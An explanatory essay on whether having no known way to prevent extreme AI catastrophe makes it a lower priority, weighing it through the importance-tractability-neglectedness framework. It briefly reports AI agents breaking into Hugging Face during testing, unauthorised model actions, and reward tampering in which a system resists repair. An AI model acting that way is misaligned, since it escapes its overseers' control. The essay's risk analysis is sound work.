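# Does having no known way to prevent an extreme AI catastrophe make it a lower priority?

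## The claim that no one knows how to prevent an AI catastrophe

An extreme AI catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since at least 2023, AI companies and independent researchers have said publicly that they do not know how to prevent one. People who accept this draw different conclusions. Some decide to spend their money and careers on other problems, where they can expect results. Others think such a dangerous gap in knowledge calls for more research, and still others think nobody should build AI systems that could cause such a catastrophe until someone knows how to prevent it.

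### What makes a catastrophe extreme

"Loss of control" needs defining because people use the phrase for very different events. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that a search of the AI literature and other safety-critical industries found no common, clear definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By that wording, a company that spends an afternoon unable to shut down one model has arguably lost control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use a much stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

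*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework on the difference between cases where recovery is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. Only the second kind is permanent, so only that kind counts as an extreme catastrophe. Such a catastrophe need not kill everyone. The paper's list of possible results includes dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours ranks such futures with extinction because the transition would be irreversible and the survivors would have no further chance to shape what happens.

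*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include people passively ceding control, as well as AI systems undermining it in pursuit of their own goals. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to cases where AI systems actively undermine it.

Fraud, job losses and single cyberattacks fall outside the definition of an extreme AI catastrophe, however bad they get. Police, employers and governments can still respond to them. Bengio and colleagues treat them as separate risks and cite separate evidence for them, including well-documented scams and signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed jobs. The definition also excludes the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because people were still in control. Nolan (2026)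 reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models.

How close that break-in came to a real takeover attempt is a matter of judgment. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the standard methods for training chatbots, thinks it unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. In Wiblin's summary of Christiano's November 2026 lectures (*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026), the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully.

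### Who says so, and in what words

Most of the statements concern alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a small alignment failure in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The statements also concern superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

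The best-known corporate admission comes from OpenAI, which wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), "Currently, we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". Its main technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate a model's answers and trains the model towards the answers they rate well. OpenAI's reason was that people cannot reliably rate the work of something much smarter than they are, so the technique would stop working when it mattered most. OpenAI nevertheless called the problem "tractable", promised it a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and set itself four years to solve it, until July 2027. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have that system do much of the remaining work.

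Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go much further. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call the challenge "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasons. Engineers grow an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody can predict its behaviour from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare alignment with three unforgiving kinds of engineering: space probes, whose defects often show only after launch; nuclear reactors, where a reaction can escalate faster than its operators can respond; and computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for the one case the designers missed.

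Kraus finds this argument weaker than it looks. Other comparisons would make alignment seem easier, and Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy with evolution leaves out the engineers who can stop a training run, test the system and change it. He also thinks it is hard to rule out that near-future AI systems will help with the research while remaining safe enough to use. He holds that no one yet knows how difficult alignment will be, which is close to what OpenAI admitted in 2023. The book makes the stronger claim that a solution lies beyond present human skill. Yudkowsky and Soares have argued for that claim but haven't proved it, and the lack of a known solution doesn't establish it.

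The most broadly based statement comes from Bengio and colleagues, whose February 2026 report drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They write that alignment "in general remains an open scientific problem" and that researchers "cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended". They find it unclear whether existing lines of research will be enough as systems grow more capable, though they call some newer ones potentially promising. They also report that experts disagree about whether catastrophic loss of control is plausible at all, and judge that systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so it predates the break-ins of 2026.

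Later statements from inside the companies are blunter. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him. According to Nolan, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both Anthropic and OpenAI hope that more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe, which is much the same plan as in 2023.

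In November, Aaron Scher of MIRI said of superintelligence that "we don't know how to do that safely", in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report by the Washington State public-affairs broadcaster TVW. According to Wiblin's summary, Christiano says in his lectures that none of the proposed fixes can yet be relied on to work. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was more hopeful. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him warning that people may lose control of self-improving AI, but also saying he strongly believes a good outcome is possible if the whole industry departs from its "default path".

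These people are well placed to know whether a method exists, so their agreement that none does is good evidence. They are less able to judge whether anyone will find one, and they disagree about it.

### What people conclude from it

The clearest statement of the conclusion that one should work on something else comes from 80,000 Hours, which rejects it. It describes someone who believes that the risks are major but doubts that more research or policy work would accomplish much, and so decides not to focus on them. The sceptics TVW mentions make a different argument, that talk of doomsday distracts from AI's more immediate effects. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds a position that doesn't depend on whether prevention is possible, because he thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and worries more about centralised control of the technology.

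A warning without a remedy also has less influence on the public. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon's post named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and that a friend who asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse would find no answer in it. Forlini calls the issue incredibly serious and wants more specific warnings. Her column is evidence of how readers react when nobody tells them what to do, not of whether further work would help.

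In 2023, OpenAI treated its lack of a solution as a reason to ask machine-learning researchers to change fields and look for one. 80,000 Hours likewise thinks it could make sense for many more people to work on the problem, even if the chance of success is low. For those who put the chance of an AI takeover at only one percent, it points out that anyone facing the same odds of a plane crash would want people working to make the plane safer. The comparison shows that one percent is a large risk, but aircraft engineers know how to make planes safer, so it is little help in deciding whether to prioritize a danger that nobody knows how to prevent.

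A third group sees the lack of a known method as a more direct reason to act, since people can decline to build a machine they cannot control. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a halt for this reason. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. One signatory, the faith leader Johnnie Moore, spoke of machines "that nobody knows how to control".

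A person can hold both of the last two views. Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down now, and he also leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup in case today's alignment methods fail completely.

### The argument for lower priority, step by step

The case for working on something else uses two ideas from economics and decision theory. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives saved. Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money or work, as opposed to the average over all units. The first smoke alarm in a flat may save a family, while the tenth adds almost nothing.

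1. Effort should go where the next unit does the most good.
2. Nobody knows a method of preventing the worst outcomes from AI.
3. Where nobody knows a method, more effort achieves little.
4. So these scenarios deserve less effort than their size suggests.

The argument is meant for people who accept that the danger is large, and estimates of its size vary widely. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Scher told TVW that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", which matches the answer to the narrower question.

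Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to premise 1 as a rule for donors or people choosing a career. It fits researchers inside the laboratories less well. In his appeal to them, Coxon asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". They have to decide whether to keep adding to a danger, which is a different question from how much good an extra hour of prevention work would do.

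People who otherwise agree on little reject Premise 2. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, whom 80,000 Hours cites for the view that AI is easy to control, think existing techniques already do much to control it, though they still put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at roughly 1 percent. MIRI's researchers think those techniques are hopeless for superintelligence, but they reject the premise for another reason. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, but they also say that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. For them, refusing to build the system is a known method. Whether the premise holds therefore depends largely on what counts as a method and how sure one has to be that it works.

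Most of the disagreement is over premise 3. In 2023, OpenAI affirmed premise 2 and denied premise 3 on the same page, citing ideas that had shown promise in early experiments, better measures of progress, and current models on which researchers could test their proposals. 80,000 Hours also considers the problem tractable, meaning roughly that it expects added resources to solve a worthwhile share of it. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the best support for premise 3, at least for technical research. Kraus reports their claim that people cannot tell which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right, and considers it rather bold. If they are right, a larger field would produce more proposals without making AI any safer.

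The phrase "achieves little" is also vague. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million sounds like very little, but with 8.3 billion people alive, it saves about 8,300 lives in expectation. A defender of premise 3 has to say whether more effort would achieve even that much.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't by itself support the advice people draw from it, which is to work on something else. Suppose the size of the danger alone would justify a hundred times the present effort, and the lack of a known method reduces this to twenty times. The scenarios would then deserve much less effort than their size suggests, but still twenty times what they get now. The advice also depends on how much effort already goes into the problem and what the same effort would achieve elsewhere.

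## Importance, tractability and neglectedness, and how they are applied to AI

Donors and career advisers often have to compare very different problems, such as malaria and advanced AI, and many do so by estimating three quantities. Importance is how much good it does to solve a given share of a problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources should solve, on average. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one more dollar or worker represents, so it falls as a field grows. The claim that effort achieves little when nobody knows a method is about tractability. Whether it makes AI a lower priority also depends on importance and neglectedness.

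### The three ratios

The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, defines each quantity as a ratio:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

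Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness together cancels out "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources". This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value of work on the problem.

In a talk called "Prospecting for Gold", Cotton-Barratt (2016) takes the value of a little extra work and multiplies it by terms that cancel. He admits that this is mathematically trivial, but he thinks people can interpret and measure the separate factors more easily than the whole. In his version, neglectedness is one divided by the amount of work already under way. An extra dollar increases a $1 million budget by one millionth and a $100 million budget by one hundred-millionth. He calls tractability an elasticity, the economists' term for the percentage change in one thing that follows a one percent change in another.

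Some invented numbers show how the formula works for AI. Suppose that solving the whole problem would lower the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, that 1,000 people work on it, and that doubling their number would solve 1 percent of it. The extra 1,000 people would together lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Each of them would lower it by one in a million, saving about 8,300 lives in expectation. At these stakes, that would be an extraordinarily good use of 1,000 careers, even with 99 percent of the problem left unsolved.

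80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* converts the ratios to scores on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so that users can add scores instead of multiplying ratios. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, scores 8 if doubling the direct effort would solve the whole problem, 4 if it would solve 1 percent, and 0 if it would solve 0.01 percent. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by four points or more. It considers a gap of three points, roughly a thirtyfold difference in estimated value, a close call.

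### From checklist to formula

Holden Karnofsky devised the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The project later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. According to the EA Forum entry, Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the formal version in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours presented it under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt prefers "uncrowdedness" to "neglectedness" because some people call an area neglected when they mean that it deserves more resources.

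80,000 Hours scored solvability qualitatively for a while, then redefined it as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, which tied the score to the formula. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* describes how the approach spread to Giving What We Can, a group that promotes effective charities, and into Will MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. It also says that using several criteria is appealing because a major error in one part of the research does less damage. That may be true of a loose checklist, but if someone multiplies the factors, a tenfold error in one of them produces a tenfold error in the answer.

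The framework suits problems with diminishing returns, where the first people to work on them take the best opportunities. Cotton-Barratt's example from AI safety is that the first book on superintelligence was a big deal and the 101st would matter much less. MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder later replaced neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how the work already being done affects the value of additional work. Their version also covers problems where each extra unit of work achieves at least as much as the last.

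Anyone who knows all three ratios already knows the marginal value and doesn't need the framework. Where good data exist, analysts can compare the cost of a healthy year of life across medical programmes directly. 80,000 Hours developed its version for cases where they can't, including "any field in which no interventions are known". Few people could say how much good an extra $1,000 would do for AI safety, but they can at least try to estimate how good a solution would be, how much the field spends, and what might happen if that spending doubled.

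The framework can therefore still be applied to AI when there is no known way to prevent a catastrophe, but the tractability score is much less reliable. 80,000 Hours says that tractability is typically the hardest factor to score, and that the score usually rests on judgement when a solution needs new techniques.

### What tractability does not mean

A problem can be tractable even when nobody has a solution. Researchers work on diseases that have no cure, and 80,000 Hours treats the strong record of medical research as a reason to expect progress, though nobody can prove in advance that it will come. It also looks for unproven ideas that are cheap to test, and for long shots that would make a huge contribution if they worked. Only one of its four rules of thumb asks for interventions backed by rigorous evidence. A known solution doesn't guarantee tractability either. Burning less coal would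 cut carbon emissions, but doubling the budgets of campaigners against coal might barely change how much the world burns.

Tractability depends on how much extra effort changes the chance of solving a problem, not on how high that chance is. 80,000 Hours gives a 10 percent chance of solving all of a problem the same score as a certainty of solving a tenth of it, though it concedes that a risk-averse person might not value the two equally. Suppose that doubling the work on AI would raise the chance of averting a catastrophe from 3 percent to 4 percent, while doubling the work on some other danger would raise the chance of success from 95 percent to 95.1 percent. If the stakes were equal, doubling the AI work would do ten times as much good, even though it would still have a 96 percent chance of failing.

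Tractability is easy to confuse with how much a day's work achieves, which is what people usually have in mind when they call a problem hard. In the formula, progress per day of work is tractability multiplied by neglectedness. Doubling a field of ten people takes ten recruits, while doubling a field of 10,000 takes 10,000. If both doublings would produce the same progress, the two problems are equally tractable, but one extra researcher achieves a thousand times more in the smaller field. A critic who marks alignment down as hard because each new researcher adds so little, and again because the field is crowded, may have counted the same fact twice. 80,000 Hours gives double counting as one reason it moved from an informal comparison to exact definitions.

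### When the estimates depend on each other

Multiplying three average values gives the right answer only if the quantities are unrelated. Suppose someone flips a coin to decide which of two puzzles to put in a box. One pays $1,000, but a person with an hour to work on it has only a 0.1 percent chance of solving it. The other pays $1, and the same person has a 99 percent chance of solving it.

An hour on the $1,000 puzzle is worth $1 on average and an hour on the $1 puzzle is worth 99 cents, so an hour spent on the box is worth about $1. Multiplying the average prize of $500.50 by the average chance of success, just under 50 percent, gives about $250. That figure is far too high because the large prize comes only with the puzzle that almost nobody can solve.

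Alignment may be a similar case. If it is easy, AI companies may solve most of it while making useful products, leaving little danger for others to remove. If it is extremely hard, the danger is large but extra research may barely reduce it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two cases are equally likely. In the easy case, the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent and doubling the research would remove half of it. In the hard case, the chance is 50 percent and doubling the research would remove a thousandth of it. Multiplying the average danger by the average share removed gives a reduction of about 6.4 percentage points. Calculating the reduction in each case and then averaging gives less than 0.3 points, so multiplying the averages overstates the value of the research more than twentyfold.

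Multiplying averages can also understate the value of work on a problem, because importance and tractability can rise together. If powerful AI arrives soon, people have less time to prepare, which raises the danger. Systems that arrive soon are also more likely to resemble the ones researchers can already study, which makes present work more useful. Multiplying the scores within each scenario before averaging avoids both overstating and understating the value. This takes more effort than filling in three scores, and the person doing it must estimate how hard the problem might be and how likely each possibility is.

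### Open Philanthropy's case in 2016

Karnofsky, who invented the framework, published one of its earliest detailed applications to AI in 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that Open Philanthropy would make the subject a major priority. He rated its importance as extremely high, its neglectedness as high and its tractability as "reasonable".

The importance rating was based on what he called transformative AI, meaning AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of it within 20 years. He expected the consequences to be good on the whole but thought that misuse or an accident could be globally catastrophic. On neglectedness, he found that only a few organisations were working to reduce such risks, and that they had little contact with mainstream AI researchers,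 who had little professional incentive to engage with the subject.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. Transformative AI could well have been more than a century away, and he worried that work on something so distant and poorly understood "could easily be futile". He had also given weight to the argument that future AI would differ so much from the AI of the day that early technical work would be irrelevant.

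Karnofsky changed his mind for two reasons. He came to think that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, which would weaken the argument about irrelevant methods. He had also talked to more people about open technical problems and concluded that researchers could start on a substantial number of them. One problem was that a sufficiently capable system that learns by maximising a reward signal might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and might then resist anyone who tried to repair it. Nobody had a general solution, but researchers could look for ways to design a system that pursues the real goal and ignores the sensor reading. Karnofsky considered a well-defined problem of this kind enough to make the work worth funding.

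He also thought that funding could help even if the particular projects failed, because it would increase the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks. He still saw "real questions" about how much useful work there was to do, but thought that reasonable potential for progress was enough to justify funding, given the importance and neglectedness of the problem.

Karnofsky checked his views with AI researchers and especially sought out sceptics. He requested 35 conversations, had 25, and met fewer strong sceptics than he expected. This is weak evidence, because a few prominent researchers he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. In 2016 he feared that the technology was too far off for useful work. People who now call the problem intractable can instead point to existing systems and to years of research that hasn't produced a solution, so his response about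 early timelines doesn't answer their objection.

### The 80,000 Hours profile

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016 and uses the framework in its profiles of the problem. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton (2022) estimated a roughly 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years. He called the problem "moderately tractable" because, although progress seemed hard, the field was young and had many avenues left to explore. He said that assessments varied enormously and that he was highly uncertain of his own.

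When a reader objected that safety work might make matters worse by speeding up AI development, Arden Koehler replied on Hilton's behalf. She agreed that it is hard to know what works and easy to do harm. She thought this made the problem less tractable and so counted against a career in the field, but not decisively. She argued that people who aim at a goal will on average move things towards it, even if they sometimes move away from it by mistake.

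Koehler's answer is reasonable as a general presumption, but work that makes a problem worse is a bigger difficulty for the framework than she allows, because it means tractability can be negative. If an extra year of research makes AI products more useful and brings dangerous systems sooner without making them safer, high importance and high neglectedness multiply the harm. 80,000 Hours accepts that some technical approaches carry this risk, and gives training models on human ratings as a possible example.

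In 2025, 80,000 Hours replaced Hilton's profile with a new one. Zershaaneh, introducing it, explained that the earlier article's case was mostly theoretical, while the new one draws on recent experiments. 80,000 Hours still calls the problem neglected and tractable. To support the claim of tractability, it lists approaches that researchers and governments could pursue, including ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, traps that reveal misbehaviour, and rules on access to computing power. The list shows that there is plenty to try, but not how much any of it would help, and 80,000 Hours shares OpenAI's doubt that training on human ratings will work for much more capable systems.

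80,000 Hours also replies to readers who accept the danger but doubt that more work will help. It cites these approaches as grounds for optimism, and argues that a person would have to think the risks extremely difficult to reduce before concluding that it is better "just to let them materialise". This second argument is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone chooses between working on AI and doing nothing. A doctor who decides to work on malaria may only believe that her next year will do more good there, not that it is better to let an AI catastrophe happen. To persuade her, 80,000 Hours needs an estimate, however rough, of how much another person would reduce the AI risk, and a comparison with what the same person could do elsewhere.

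80,000 Hours replies to the older worry that future systems will make current research obsolete. It expects powerful systems to share at least some features with present ones, and thinks an established research community would be useful even if its early methods fail. It also points out that much policy work doesn't depend on how the systems are built.

Misalignment is arguably one of the more tractable dangers from AI. If the obstacle is technical, enough research would probably overcome it, though the amount needed might be very large. Preventing other dangers, such as a drift into permanent global instability, might require international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, which no amount of research can guarantee. On this view, people might do the most good by concentrating on sudden AI takeover even if other disasters are more likely. The argument is speculative, and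 it assumes that the research can finish before the dangerous systems arrive. Even so, it is a reason to study tractability more closely than most comparisons do, with separate estimates for technical research, regulation and international agreements.

### How many people already work on it

Estimates of how many people work in the field are rough, and they measure different things. Hilton took a database of people in the field and guessed what share of each organisation's staff worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. He arrived at about 300 people worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval of roughly 100 to 1,500. He left out people still training for the work and people who, like him, wrote about it. About two-thirds of the 300 did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, policy and advocacy.

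80,000 Hours cites an analysis for 2025 that counted 1,100 people at organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. It suspects this is too low, and estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major risks from AI.

| Estimate | People | Increase from one more person |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton, 2022 | about 300 | 0.33% |
| 2025 analysis cited by 80,000 Hours | 1,100 | 0.09% |
| 80,000 Hours' own estimate, 2025 | "a few thousand" (calculated for 3,000) | 0.03% |

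Growth from 300 to 3,000 people cuts neglectedness tenfold. If importance and tractability had stayed the same, one more person would now do a tenth as much good as in 2022. This is a drop of two points on the 80,000 Hours scale, a smaller difference than 80,000 Hours considers reliable. Any growth since 2025 lowers neglectedness further. But importance has probably risen, since 80,000 Hours now expects powerful systems sooner and thinks this raises the risk.

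For the extreme scenarios, neglectedness has probably fallen less than tenfold, because the later count uses a broader definition. Hilton tried to count only people working on existential risk, while 80,000 Hours says that not all of the few thousand people in its count focus on AI systems that seek power, and it gives no breakdown. If a third of 3,000 people work on extinction or permanent loss of control, the field has grown a little more than threefold since 2022. Measuring importance by the danger of extinction requires using this narrower headcount, because the formula works only if all three ratios describe the same problem.

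The same rule stops advocates from making a problem look neglected by defining it narrowly, which they could otherwise do with almost any problem. A single poor person who receives no aid is a completely neglected cause, but helping that person isn't infinitely more valuable than helping the neighbours. Similarly, someone could define a narrow kind of AI takeover, find that nobody studies it, and credit work on that one scenario with all the benefits of preventing extinction.

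The figures for spending are older. Hilton estimated that about $50 million went into reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. He put annual spending on making AI more capable between $1 billion and $340 billion, the upper figure being the entire AI sector's revenue in 2021. Even the lower figure is twenty times the safety spending. Neglectedness in the formula depends only on the resources devoted to solving the problem, so ratios like this don't measure it, though people often cite them to show neglect. Spending on more capable systems affects the problem's priority by raising the danger or leaving safety researchers less time.

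Some of that commercial spending also pays for safety by accident. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort. Its example is ageing, where it thinks most progress probably comes from general biomedical research. AI companies likewise want models that follow instructions, whatever they think about extinction. 80,000 Hours doesn't count indirect effort in its neglectedness score. It lowers the tractability score instead, reasoning that others will already have tried many of the promising ideas. How large that adjustment should be for AI depends on whether the methods that make today's products reliable would still work on a superintelligence.

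80,000 Hours also observes that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has some 3,000 to 4,000 employees, which makes the whole AI risk field look small. Whether it is too small depends on whether we mean absolute or marginal priority, a distinction Cotton-Barratt illustrates with two gold sites. One has a little gold that is easy to reach, and the other has a great deal that takes more work. The first prospector should go to the small site and the next ten to the large one, so the large site deserves more people in total even though the first person should go elsewhere. Similarly, society as a whole could owe extreme AI risk far more than a few thousand workers, while a particular donor still does more good with the next $1,000 somewhere else. "Lower priority" can therefore mean that a cause deserves less in total or that the next dollar does less good there, and a fall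 in neglectedness affects only the second.

### Whether neglect is a warning

A field can be neglected because people have overlooked it, or because they have looked and found nothing useful to do. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of building a perpetual motion machine. Hardly anyone works on it and success would be fantastic, but he wouldn't recommend it because it doesn't seem tractable. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only when people have bad reasons for neglecting the field.

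Ageing is a closer comparison, since nobody has shown that preventing it is impossible. 80,000 Hours attributes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health to ageing in some way. Very few institutes try to prevent its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. 80,000 Hours considers this difficulty a major reason not to work on ageing now, but says the problem's size and neglect could be enough to compensate.

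Several explanations for the neglect of extreme AI risk have little to do with difficulty. Karnofsky found in 2016 that the culture and institutions of AI research offered few rewards for studying it. Hilton noted in 2022 that the field had barely existed ten years earlier, so there were few senior people to train newcomers. 80,000 Hours adds that society undervalues future generations, who would lose the most from extinction. The growth in staff since 2022 fits these explanations, because people do not usually join a field that they have examined and found hopeless. But it is not strong evidence, since growing fear of AI could attract people whether or not their work helps.

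When nobody has worked on a problem, the first attempts show whether progress is possible, and 80,000 Hours counts this information as part of the value of the work. New work on AI safety provides less of this information because a few thousand people are already in the field. Their results, good or bad, are now better evidence of its tractability than the field's size is.

AI researchers' opinions are a partial check on whether alignment is neglected because it is difficult. In 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed thousands of them. According to 80,000 Hours, 41 percent of respondents called alignment a "very important problem" and another 13 percent placed it among the most important in the field. A majority also rated it "harder" or "much harder" than other problems in AI. This gives the sceptic some support, because the respondents are familiar with those other problems.

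But 70 percent of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority than it did. As a group, they did not treat difficulty as a reason to give up, though "AI safety research" covers more than alignment and some of them may have been thinking of milder dangers. The survey also compared alignment only with other work in AI. A donor choosing between alignment and malaria can learn from it that many experts think alignment is important and hard, but would still have to estimate how much an extra dollar could change.

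## What "no known method" can mean

People who say that nobody knows how to prevent an AI catastrophe may believe any of four things:

- Researchers have candidate methods, but nobody has shown that any of them works.
- Nobody has a line of attack, meaning a concrete first step with some chance of leading to a solution.
- Prevention is impossible in principle, whatever anyone tries.
- A method exists, but the people who would have to use it probably won't.

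An extra year of work is worth far more on some of these readings than on others.

### Candidates that nobody has shown to work

Most researchers who call alignment unsolved, including Bengio and colleagues, mean that the existing methods are unproven. To support the claim in this sense, someone has to point to a method that improves the behaviour of existing systems and to the lack of good evidence that it would still work on a system capable of taking over.

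That evidence is unusually hard to get. Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to see whether it seizes control, the way doctors can try a new drug on volunteers. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) notes that people may get several attempts at controlling weaker systems but only one at the hardest case. A method could therefore be good enough and still be unproven when someone has to rely on it.

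Suppose researchers have ten candidate methods, each with an independent 5 percent chance of working on a superintelligence. The chance that at least one works is about 40 percent, but developers who have to pick one and can't tell which is best still have only a 5 percent chance of success. An eleventh method would raise the 40 percent by three points without improving the developers' 5 percent chance, so the next researcher would do more good by finding a way to test the ten. The methods' chances may also not be independent. For example, they could all fail if they all assume that a system which behaves well under observation will behave well unobserved.

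On this reading, more effort can achieve a lot, provided that tests on weaker systems give some evidence about stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that people can tell good proposals from bad ones. If they are right, testing loses much of its value.

### No line of attack

The best-known argument for leaving a problem alone until someone has a way to attack it comes from Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent 30 years at AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs. In *You And Your Research*, Hamming (1986) recalled that nobody there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. "They are not important problems because we do not have an attack," he said.

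Hamming used "important" in an unusual sense. Time travel might be very important if judged by the good a solution would do, but Hamming explicitly set the consequences aside and asked only whether a scientist has a reasonable way to begin, which is a question about tractability. He was also advising individual scientists on how to do great work in a single lifetime, and someone who spends that lifetime on antigravity will probably achieve nothing. A society deciding how many people should work on a threat to its survival has a different aim.

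But he also said that great scientists keep in mind 10 to 20 important problems they are still looking for a way to attack, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. By his own definition, those problems shouldn't count as important yet. Waiting for an idea does little harm in the case of time travel, since nobody dies if it arrives a century late. With AI, a company may build the dangerous system before anyone has the idea.

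Some people at MIRI think alignment is in this position. Around 2022, Rob Bensinger described MIRI's view as "we don't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem". In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that humanity's technical understanding was vastly lower than the problem was likely to require, and that most of the field's work either didn't address the core difficulties or assumed them away. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay written when OpenAI had about 400 employees and seven researchers on its scalable alignment team, similarly complains that very little research addressed the core difficulties and included a plan for solving them within five years.

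The essay sets a much higher bar than Hamming did. He asked only for a line of attack, which needs just a first step and some chance of success. The reward-tampering problem that Karnofsky described in 2016 met that standard. People disagree about whether work on such problems helps with the core difficulty, and outsiders can't easily judge that.

Nobody can prove that a problem has no workable approach, since one good idea would refute the claim. The best available evidence is a long record of failure by capable people, and for alignment that record is short. A commenter on MIRI's update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever formed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, and thought their failure was weak evidence that the situation was doomed. The count depends on what counts as original, but even if it were several times higher, the sample would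 be small.

If there is no line of attack, the next step should be to look for one. Bensinger himself suggested that hundreds of people try hundreds of different angles. If 200 people each had a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a good first step in a year, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 2 percent. Whether that chance justifies 200 person-years of work depends on the stakes, which Hamming left out of his definition.

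In a footnote to the same update, MIRI reports that Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should pursue human cognitive enhancement instead of attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They evidently believe that the problem has a solution, but that it is beyond the abilities of present-day researchers.

### Impossible in principle

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further and argues that nobody can ever fully control a superintelligence. His argument has roughly these steps:

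1. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, and nobody has shown that the problem of controlling AI is.
2. The case that matters is the hardest one, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Technical progress will eventually force people to face it.
3. Nobody can fully control such a system.
4. Partial control is not enough, because where humanity's existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety".
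5. The control problem therefore has no solution. The best people can hope for is "Safer AI", which is not safe enough.

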